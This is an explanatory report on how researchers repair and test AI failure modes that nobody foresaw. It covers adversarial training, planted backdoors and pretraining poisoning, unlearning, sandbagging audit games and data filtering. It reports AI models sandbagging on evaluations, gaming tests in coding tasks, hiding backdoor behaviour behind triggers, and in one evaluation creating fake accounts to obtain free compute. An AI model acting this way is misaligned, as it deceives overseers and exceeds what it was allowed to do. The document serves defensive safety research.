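# Fixing AI failure modes that have never been observed in advance

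## Why patching known failures leaves others in place

A failure mode of an AI model is a kind of harmful or unintended behaviour, together with the conditions that bring it out. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to build a bomb when asked in English, but explain it when asked in Morse code. Developers usually fix a failure mode by finding an input that makes the model misbehave and then training the behaviour away. A failure mode is unforeseen if the developer has no such input when making the fix. Researchers try to fix unforeseen failure modes in several ways. Some remove material from the training data, some delete knowledge from the finished model, and others disturb the model's internal computation during training so that it learns to behave well even in conditions nobody anticipated.

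### How developers train and repair a model

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The numbers the network computes between input and output are called activations, or latents in many papers. Unlike the weights, activations change from prompt to prompt.

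Developers train a network by reducing its loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. An algorithm calculates which direction to adjust each weight to lower the loss, adjusts it slightly, and repeats the process with the next examples. Large language models go through this training in two main stages. Pre-training uses an immense collection of text, much of it from the internet, and gives the model its general knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, for instance to make the model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests.

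Fine-tuning is the usual way to fix known failures. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that it rewards or penalises a model's outputs but does not directly shape its internal knowledge. A model can stop giving bomb-making instructions and still have all the knowledge it would need to write them. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's safety training, can then bring the instructions back.

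The systematic form of search-and-patch is adversarial training: training on inputs altered to make the model fail, so that it learns to handle them. Write f for the model, θ for its weights, x_i for the training inputs, y_i for the correct outputs and L for the loss. The standard objective is then:

min over θ of Σ_i [ max over δ_i of L(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i) ], subject to ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε

The inner step looks for the alteration δ_i that does the most damage to example x_i, within a size limit ε. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. With images, δ_i is a slight change to the pixel values. Words can't be changed by slight amounts, so with text the search is done by people, or by programs that swap one token for another. In both cases, the loss includes only the failures that the search finds, so training doesn't adjust the weights to remove a failure that lies outside the limit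 ε or that no tester thought of.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a game of cat and mouse, in which attackers find a new weakness, developers train against it, and the attackers look for the next one. In a talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* (2024), the MIT researcher Stephen Casper gives the example of Cygnet, a model that the company Gray Swan AI built to be unusually robust. Within about a day of its release, testers had found simple prompts that got it to give instructions for Molotov cocktails. Defences have improved since, but a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts.

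### What three rounds of patching achieved

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how far adversarial training could go on a deliberately simple task. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), one model continued short story excerpts by a sentence, and a classifier had to block any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. The team attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote 1,492 training examples by hand. A language model then paraphrased these into 12,514 more. For the last 4,904, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements.

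The classifier became harder to fool. The average time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 to 44 without it. But they kept finding failures with the same method that had supplied the training examples. Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that most of them exploited weaknesses that had been present from the start and that three rounds of search had missed.

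Ordinary testing would not have revealed any of this. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious snippets in a test set. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that many of the failures came from the limited ability of their classifiers, which were small at 304 million parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). They expected larger models to do much better, but not to change the situation qualitatively.

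Thousands of examples of a failure can fail to teach a model to avoid it in general. One explanation from Casper and colleagues is that models memorise the examples, or learn a superficial feature they share, instead of the intended concept. A classifier could learn to flag the odd phrasing that a rewriting tool produces without getting any better at recognising injuries. Training against one kind of attack can even make a model more vulnerable to others. When the same team trained an image classifier to withstand small pixel changes and then tested it against 18 other kinds of attack, most of the versions saved during training were more vulnerable than the model they had started with.

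### Why more searching does not close the gap

One might hope to solve the problem by searching harder. The number of possible inputs rules out a complete search. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different prompts exactly 20 tokens long is

50,000^20 ≈ 9.5 × 10^93.

That is far more than the number of particles in the known universe. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. A machine that had tested a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^30.

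Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each position, 10^20 prompts would remain. Testing them at a million a second would take about three million years, and real prompts can run to thousands of tokens. Testers also can't safely skip the gibberish, because some known jailbreaks consist of unintelligible text.

Testers therefore search selectively, guided by experience and automated attacks, and report the worst behaviour they find. Che and colleagues stress that this result is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. A random sample of prompts can't rule out worse behaviour either, because it can only put an upper limit on how common failures are. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) tested whether OpenAI's model carried out such attacks in simulated environments. When the testers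 designed further scenarios by hand, they saw a broader range of misbehaviour, including setting up fake accounts to get free computing power. They considered it very unlikely that they had found every relevant form of misbehaviour.

### Backdoors and the Sleeper Agents experiment

Some failure modes are almost impossible to find by searching. A backdoor, which some papers call a "trojan", is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs. Attackers can plant backdoors by adding poisoned text to the training data, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, as few as 250 documents may be enough. Researchers also plant backdoors so that they can measure how well a repair works. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears.

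The best-known experiment of this kind is Sleeper Agents, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained backdoors into language models and found that the backdoors could survive safety training. Adversarial training, which one would expect to help most, could hide a backdoor instead of removing it, according to the summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026).

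Testers who do not know the trigger may still find prompts that set off the bad behaviour, perhaps because those prompts resemble the trigger. Training then penalises the behaviour on those prompts. The model can avoid the penalty either by dropping the behaviour altogether or by keeping it and responding only to the exact trigger, and the loss on the testers' prompts is the same in both cases. If the model becomes more selective, the testers find nothing more and the repair looks like a success. Casper and colleagues found a related problem in a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Under some settings, further training on data without triggers entrenched the planted backdoors.

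Hubinger and colleagues' experiment shows that safety training cannot be relied on to remove an existing backdoor, but because they planted the backdoors deliberately, it does not measure how often models acquire them in ordinary development. A study by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic has since tested a more realistic route, poisoned pre-training data. The Chinese news report *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (凤凰网, 2026) describes the design. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on data that included malicious instructions hidden in ordinary-looking documents, such as the notes programmers attach to code changes. The instructions linked a trigger, the string "anthropic" in a file path, to a command that runs a script from a remote computer. The team then turned the models into agents that operate a command line, using only clean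 data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty).

The backdoor survived, and with 0.1% of the pre-training text poisoned, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of triggered prompts for the largest model. The researchers drew 32 responses to each triggered prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the malicious command, so a chance of about 8% per response would be enough to produce that figure. That would still be a serious flaw in an agent that handles thousands of files. The command never appeared in response to ordinary requests, so a tester who never used the trigger would have missed the flaw.

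### Three degrees of ignorance

"Unforeseen" failures differ in how much the developer knows about them, so a repair that works for one may be useless for another.

Developers often know which subject is harmful but can't predict how people will ask about it. For example, a company that wants its model to give no help with biological weapons can still collect documents about the subject and base a repair on them.

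With a backdoor, the developer may know the bad behaviour but not its trigger. They can easily write examples of a malicious command, but would struggle to guess that a word in a file path triggers it. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by pushing the activations in a fixed direction while the models ran. A direction computed from the trigger worked better than one computed from a set of general questions, which did no better than random directions. But the researchers note that someone who has downloaded a tampered model would not know the trigger.

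In the hardest case, the developer knows neither the behaviour nor the trigger, so they can't collect examples of the failure and can work only from what the model is supposed to do.

### Passive and active scoping

Casper uses the word "scoping" for removing capabilities a model should not have. Passive scoping keeps only the capabilities the task needs, like a whitelist, while active scoping removes specific things the developer names, like a blacklist. Either could remove knowledge of chemistry from a model that answers questions about a bank's accounts, but only passive scoping would also remove dangerous knowledge that nobody had thought to list.

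Scoping in this sense is stricter than teaching a model to decline. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions within a set task and refuse everything else. That worked well, and simple fine-tuning did best when the researchers had a diverse set of irrelevant questions to train on. But refusal training leaves the capability in the weights, where a jailbreak may reach it. If the capability is really gone, a jailbreak can't bring it out, however the prompt is worded.

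The main methods line up with the three degrees of ignorance roughly as follows.

| What the developer knows | Kind of scoping | Methods that can use this knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful subject, but not the prompts | Active | Filtering the subject out of the training data; confining it to weights that the developer can delete; unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses the knowledge |
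| The bad behaviour, but not its trigger | Active | Latent adversarial training (altering activations instead of inputs) aimed at that behaviour |
| Neither | Passive | Training only on data the task needs; distillation, which trains a fresh model to imitate the old one's outputs on the task; pruning weights the task does not use; limits on how far fine-tuning may change the model; latent adversarial training without a particular target |

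The match is loose, since some methods fit more than one row. Passive scoping requires the least knowledge from the developer, but it has drawbacks. A model trained only on narrow data may be too weak for the job, and it may still infer harmful things from harmless material. Passive scoping also cannot remove a failure that relies on the same abilities as the task. For example, the backdoored agents in the poisoning study had to write shell commands to be useful, and the backdoor required only that ability. In such cases, the repair has to break the link between the trigger and the behaviour while preserving the ability.

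## Testing a repair when the flaw is unknown

Developers can check most repairs by giving the model the input that used to make it misbehave. They have no such input for an unforeseen failure mode, so they need a substitute test. They can plant a flaw and apply the repair method without using any knowledge of it, keep some kinds of attack out of training and test on those, or try to bring back knowledge that the repair should have deleted. Each of these tests supports a more limited conclusion than "the repair works".

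### How much a clean result proves

The simplest check is to run the repaired model on many inputs and count the failures. Suppose a tester runs n independent tests and sees none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes all n tests, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from −ln 0.05 (2.996). After 3,000 passed tests with no failures, the bound is about 0.1%, so a model that handles a million requests a day could still fail a thousand times daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million passed tests with no failures.

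The bound also holds only for inputs like those in the test. If such inputs never include a backdoor's trigger, as with ordinary requests to the poisoned command-line agents, the backdoor does not raise p. The test inputs should also be independent, because a thousand rewordings of one prompt are much weaker evidence than a thousand unrelated prompts.

### Planted flaws

With a planted flaw, the tester knows the trigger and can measure the attack success rate before and after a repair made without that knowledge. Researchers call a model with a deliberate flaw a model organism, by analogy with laboratory mice. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that researchers use model organisms because, with naturally occurring misbehaviour, they often don't know what the model really does and so have nothing to score a method against.

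Casper and colleagues used this procedure on an image classifier. They planted eight backdoors, four triggered by a small patch and four by a natural feature that some photographs already contained. They then fine-tuned the classifier on clean images with each method they were comparing, and tried the triggers only afterwards. They planted eight more backdoors in a text classifier, each by repeating one mislabelled example 250 times in the training data.

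Suppose a method removes eight planted flaws out of eight. If its true success rate is q, the chance of eight successes in a row is q^8, and the 95% lower bound is the value at which this chance is 5%:

q = 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69.

So a method that fixes all eight flaws could still fail on almost a third of similar flaws. Raising the lower bound on its success rate to 90% takes 29 successes out of 29, and raising it to 99% takes 299 out of 299. The bound applies only to flaws from the same population as the eight, so success with patches on photographs is weak evidence that the method would work on a chatbot with a secret political loyalty.

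The calculation also treats the eight flaws as independent, which is doubtful if they are all in one model. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers installed up to four backdoors in the same agent and then trained away one whose trigger they knew. Across the experiments, this also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) offers a possible explanation, reporting that backdoors planted in the same task can change a model's activations in very similar ways even when their triggers differ. This helps with repair, but it means that eight successes in one model may be closer to one independent success than to eight. Testing one flaw in each of eight separately trained models would be better.

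### Held-out classes of attack

A tester can also withhold a whole kind of attack. In 2019, most researchers working on robust image classifiers trained and tested them on the same attack, a change to the pixels within a mathematical limit. The usual limits were L∞, which caps the change to any single pixel, and L2, which caps the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a suite of six attacks to use only for testing. One attack caps the total size of the pixel changes (L1), one warps the image, and one alters its compressed JPEG form. The other three cover parts of the image with fog, snow or a striped pattern called Gabor noise. An algorithm tunes each attack against the classifier, for instance by adjusting the brightness and direction of the snowflakes.

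Some attacks are stronger than others, so raw accuracies are hard to compare. Kang and colleagues therefore scored a model on each attack A at six strengths, ε_1 to ε_6:

UAR(A) = 100 × Σ_k Acc(A, ε_k) / Σ_k ATA(A, ε_k)

Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack. ATA is the best accuracy that a standard network achieved after training against that attack, so a score of 100 means the model does as well as one trained against it. The overall score is the average over the six attacks. Testing at several strengths matters because one model that seemed robust to slight warping failed when the warping was stronger.

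An ordinary classifier scored 14.0 overall. Training against L∞ changes with a limit of 4 raised the overall score to 42.3 and the score on L∞ attacks to 72.1. With a limit of 16, the score on L∞ attacks rose to 89.1, but the score on the held-out attacks fell to 37.5. A developer who tested only on L∞ attacks would have taken the higher limit for an improvement.

Casper and colleagues took the 18 kinds of attack in their image experiment from a version of this suite that they cite under Kaufmann's name. They left out two others because those resembled the attacks they used in training.

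Held-out attacks become less useful the more they are used. Once developers choose methods by their scores on a suite of held-out attacks, those attacks are no longer unforeseen, even if no model trains on them. The suite is also limited to attacks that some researcher was able to think of.

### Blinded games

When the same people plant a flaw and repair it, what they know about the flaw can influence how they set up the repair. Blinded games avoid this by having different teams plant the flaw and repair it.

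TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, did this on a large scale from 2020. Its evaluators trained models with and without backdoors and withheld the test models from the competing teams, who submitted software to detect which ones had backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams kept overfitting their detectors to the quirks of each round, so the detectors did less well on other data and other types of backdoor.

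Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a smaller game with language models. Sandbagging means concealing one's abilities during an evaluation. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. One, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model on a wide range of tasks unless the prompt began with a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and recovered when its tool descriptions were indented by two spaces instead of four. The other three models were harmless, but the red team had trained odd habits into two of them, such as using double negatives or suddenly switching languages, to cause false alarms.

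The blue team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had trained any of the models. It could not try to trace the models to their originals or use comparisons between the five as evidence, but it had one weaker model that it knew to be honest. It had to disclose any leak of information. To win, it had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each harmless model at most 50%, and support every accusation with evidence that a referee found clear.

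In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, suspected all three harmless ones, and named Cedar as the only one fit to deploy. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each.

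The fine-tuning worked better as a repair. Training on a single correct answer to a task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises during the game and confirmed it only afterward. The same training also improved some harmless models, one of them by ten percentage points, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect.

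Audits measure whether someone can find a flaw, which is a different task from removing it. A repair can work on a flaw that no auditor has found. Even after someone discovers a backdoor, removing it completely without harming the model remains an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of flaws. They trained language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, self-promotion, invented citations, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was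 right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its runs when it could only use ordinary chat. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from models trained on documents, where success reached 83–87%, depending on how the models were trained not to confess. The gain was modest on models trained on conversations, and it mostly disappeared with the stronger of the two methods of training against confession. AuditBench scores only whether the investigator finds the hidden behaviour, but its models would also suit tests of repair, because the researchers can measure how strongly each model shows that behaviour.

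In the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), teams tried to remove backdoors from language models. According to the challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, they received no training data, no description of the backdoor and no clean copy of the model. The final score was the geometric mean of usefulness on clean inputs and success at suppressing the backdoor. The winning team scored 91.0, ahead of a model trained on clean data from the start, which scored 87.4. However, teams were only partly blind to the flaw. They practised on examples with triggers, and in the final round they received triggered inputs, without the correct answers, for new models. They also submitted the models' outputs rather than the repaired models, so a team could in principle do well by cleaning up suspicious inputs and leaving the flaw in place.

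### Relearning tests

A repair meant to remove knowledge or a capability may only make it harder to reach. To test for this, researchers can run a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the repaired model and check whether the knowledge or capability returns quickly.

Retraining a model on the deleted facts could simply teach them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by splitting the facts into two sets, T and V, so that knowing the facts in T does not help anyone to guess those in V. One of their datasets consisted of the years of 20th-century events. They removed both sets from the model, retrained it on T alone and tested it on V. If the answers in V come back, the model must have kept them. The result is a ratio:

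recovery rate = accuracy on V of the repaired model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pre-training, at least 88% of the original model's accuracy returned with every method tested. This recovery rate would not fall to zero even if a method deleted everything, because guessing on four-option questions gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 75%, complete removal would give a recovery rate of about 33%.

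Relearning tests can also make a repair look worse than it is. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on the retain set alone can give a model some knowledge of the forget set, even if it has never seen the forget set. The question format also mattered. In one case, retraining nearly restored the original accuracy when the researchers scored the letter of the chosen answer, but helped little when they scored its text. A fair test therefore needs a control model that never learned the facts and goes through the same retraining. Only recovery beyond the control's shows that the repair left knowledge behind.

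### Detectors that need no trigger

A detector that works without the trigger could help to judge a repair in a model where nobody planted a flaw. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden one. The researchers then give both models a broader set of prompts and measure how much their activations differ. A large difference suggests the suspect model is computing something that ordinary prompts do not bring out.

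Prompts that resemble the trigger also stand out. One test model had a backdoor that responded to people obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that just mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7. An auditor who read down the list could work out roughly what the trigger was.

The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. The table gives two of their measures. The ranking score is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour are all at the top of the list. The trigger score is how far actual trigger prompts are from harmless ones, in standard deviations.

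| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Ranking score of a random order | Trigger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight backdoors | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 | 7.0–205 |
| Sandbagging (Gemma-2) | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 |
| Gaming the tests in coding tasks (OLMo) | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 |
| Political censorship (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 |
| Political censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

The method did worst on the two censorship cases, the only ones whose models came from commercial developers rather than from researchers who had planted a flaw. The perfect score for OLMo is based on a single relevant group of prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, because they expected any large collection of prompts to include some. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, no ordinary prompt resembles it, and the method cannot be expected to find it.

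A tester could judge a repair by running the detector before and after it. Each run would need a freshly matched copy, because the repair itself changes the activations on ordinary prompts. If a group of prompts stands out before the repair but not after, that is some evidence that the flaw is gone. It is unclear how strong this evidence is, because Haselhorst and colleagues tested detection and not repair. When they planted the Harry Potter backdoor, the signal appeared within a few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably. A signal that persists after a repair might therefore come from a remnant that no longer affects the model's behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues also warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

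### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The main objection to nearly all of these tests is that planted flaws may be easier or harder to deal with than natural ones. Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow dataset, whereas a natural flaw develops during main training, alongside everything else the model learns.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a flaw affects how easily it is detected. They used seven training methods to give small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that examine activations varied widely in how well they detected the quirks, depending on the method. Quirks were often harder to detect when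 the researchers worked them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise, than when they used the usual fine-tuning. Passing a quirk to a new model by distillation generally made it much harder still to detect.

TrojAI's results partly support this. In one round, the evaluators accepted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and the four best detectors identified every affected model. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, results varied widely, and the worst was little better than guessing. But in an earlier round with question-answering models, most detectors did about as well when the backdoors were weaker.

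There is also evidence that planting a flaw can make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 models with planted quirks from the suite by Szablewski and colleagues, using the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. The lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Crude planting damages a model, and the damage may obscure the quirk. Taylor and colleagues likewise suspect that the sandbagging their red team trained directly was harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident, because the models did not need to reason about it in writing.

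Most of this evidence is about finding flaws, but Deeb and Roger made a direct comparison for removal. They fine-tuned a model on the birth years of invented people and then tried to remove that knowledge. Their results suggest that unlearning looks more robust on facts planted this way than on facts from pre-training. Taylor and colleagues have a similar concern about their one-example repair, which may work better on a model with a password than on one that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals. A high removal score on flaws planted by fine-tuning therefore probably overstates how well the repair would remove natural ones, by an unknown amount. Researchers can reduce the problem by planting the same flaw in several ways, including during pre-training, and reporting the worst result.

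Natural flaws can resemble planted ones. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans" in models that nobody had tampered with. For example, a classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may come to rely on the grass to recognize them, and an attacker can exploit this in the same way as a planted trigger. Such weaknesses often caused false alarms in TrojAI's detectors, which suggests that the two kinds of flaw can look similar inside a model.

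### Weighing a repair against lost capability

A model that gives a blank response to every prompt has no backdoors but is useless, so testers need to measure how a repair affects ordinary performance as well as which flaws it removes. Most methods have a setting for their strength, and a stronger setting usually lowers ordinary performance. Casper and colleagues ran each method with several settings, saved versions of the model during training, and plotted each version by its performance on clean data and its robustness. A version is dominated if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The versions that are not dominated make up the Pareto frontier.

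Kang and colleagues' results can be read in this way. The table shows seven of the 13 classifiers they compared.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Score on held-out attacks | On the frontier of all 13? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 14.0 | Yes |
| L2, limit 600 | 84.7 | 40.0 | Yes |
| L∞, limit 4 | 83.9 | 42.3 | Yes |
| L2, limit 1,200 | 82.3 | 46.8 | Yes |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8 | 50.7 | Yes |
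| L∞, limit 32 | 70.8 | 31.8 | No |
| L2, limit 4,800 | 68.3 | 50.5 | No |

Other classifiers do better than the last two on both measures, so there is no reason to choose either. Among the rest, the choice depends on how much accuracy the user is willing to give up. Comparing methods at a single setting can mislead. L∞ training with a limit of 4 seems to give more protection than L2 training with a limit of 600, but doubling the L2 limit reverses the order and lowers clean accuracy by 2.4 points.

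Contests need a single number to rank entrants, but that number hides the trade-off between keeping a model useful and suppressing its backdoor. The Anti-BAD Challenge uses a geometric mean, so a repair that scores 90 for usefulness and 60 for suppression gets about 73, the same as one that scores 60 for usefulness and 90 for suppression.

The measure of capability also has to cover the abilities that a repair might damage. Wang and colleagues compared two models that each showed the same planted quirk 71% of the time. One answered ordinary chat questions normally, while the other kept repeating itself. A repair could do similar damage, and a tester who checked only the attack success rate would not notice.

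## Filtering the training data

Developers who know which subject is harmful can remove text about it before training, so that the model has little knowledge for a jailbreak to extract. But if they later find a gap in the filter, they have to train the model again to fix it.

### A filter step by step

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete filter and tests its effects. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers and instructions. They wanted to remove biology knowledge related to bioweapons but fairly harmless in itself, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

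The filter begins with a blocklist. A language model read 15,231 papers on the target subject and picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. It then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The final list had 6,178 terms. Documents containing at least two of them went on to the next step. Searching for words takes little compute, and this step cleared more than 91% of the web documents without further checks.

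Many flagged documents are harmless. A news report about a vaccine, for example, could easily contain two of the terms. The second step is therefore a classifier, a small language model trained to judge whether a text is really about the target subject. The researchers trained theirs on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had a model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the subject in other forms.

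The classifier estimates the probability that each passage is on the target subject, and the developer removes any document with a passage that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more harmful text but also more harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, so one passage with a probability of just over 1% was enough to remove a whole document.

Removing documents leaves a smaller training set with less science in it. To make up for this, the researchers added documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared. Running both filtering steps on all the data would have added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

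### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues compared two main versions of the filter. The strong version used only the blocklist and removed everything it flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The weak version did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%.

They then tested the models on four-choice questions about the target subject. In one test, the prompt included all four options. In the other, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives. Guessing gives 25% accuracy on both.

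| Model | Target subject, options shown (%) | Target subject, options hidden (%) | Average on four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They did better when the options were shown, but this is weak evidence that they still had the knowledge, because multiple-choice tests often contain clues to the answers. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of this benchmark. The researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may remain.

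The filter had little effect on general ability. The researchers trained these models only until the unfiltered one reached about 50% on the original benchmark, so the results don't show how well filtering works on a model with expert knowledge of the subject.

### Relearning the missing knowledge

Filtering did especially well in relearning tests. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on papers about the target subject for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning the subject more than ten times longer than models protected only by safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text also left the filtered models without knowledge of the subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its own activations on harmful text.

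Even so, 10,000 steps is not much fine-tuning. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material may be harder to obtain than computing power. The dataset they used in the attack, together with its benchmarks, cost more than $200,000 to make.

A filtered model can still use knowledge that someone puts in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. An agent that can search the web could therefore recover much of what the filter removed, at least where the information is public.

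Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented it from using the abstracts. The combination also held up better than filtering alone against prompts containing example questions and answers, and against direct changes to the model's activations. But no model withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, expecting this to make the true facts harder to learn. The false training gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the target subject. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

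### Counting a filter's mistakes

Two numbers describe a filter's mistakes. Precision is the share of removed documents that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter removes. On a labelled test set, the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%. Suppose a filter with these values processes 100 million documents, of which 4 million are harmful:

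harmful documents removed = 0.98 × 4,000,000 = 3,920,000

all documents removed = 3,920,000 / 0.44 ≈ 8,900,000

harmless documents removed ≈ 8,900,000 − 3,920,000 ≈ 5,000,000

harmful documents missed = 4,000,000 − 3,920,000 = 80,000

The filter reduces the harmful share of the data from 4% to about 0.09%, but more than half of what it removes is harmless.

Precision also depends on how common harmful documents are. They made up about a third of the test set and are probably much rarer on the web. If only 400,000 of the 100 million documents were harmful and the filter still removed 8.9 million, it would miss only 8,000 harmful documents, but its precision would be about 4%, meaning that nearly everything it removed would be harmless.

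A better classifier reduces both kinds of mistake but costs more to run. Anthropic faced this tradeoff in a 2025 experiment on filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It compared classifiers by their F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). The best classifier used the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model and scored 0.96. Running it on the whole training set would have cost too much, so Anthropic used a much smaller one that scored 0.94.

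### Removing words instead of documents

The filter discards much of the harmless text because it removes whole documents. It may remove a long article on farming because of one sentence about a disease. Keeping the article is also risky, because models can learn from short passages. The early language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving knowledge of related biology. In one version, the model could read the flagged tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder so the model couldn't read them. Among models that knew equally little about medicine, those trained with token filtering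 were better at biology than those trained with document filtering.

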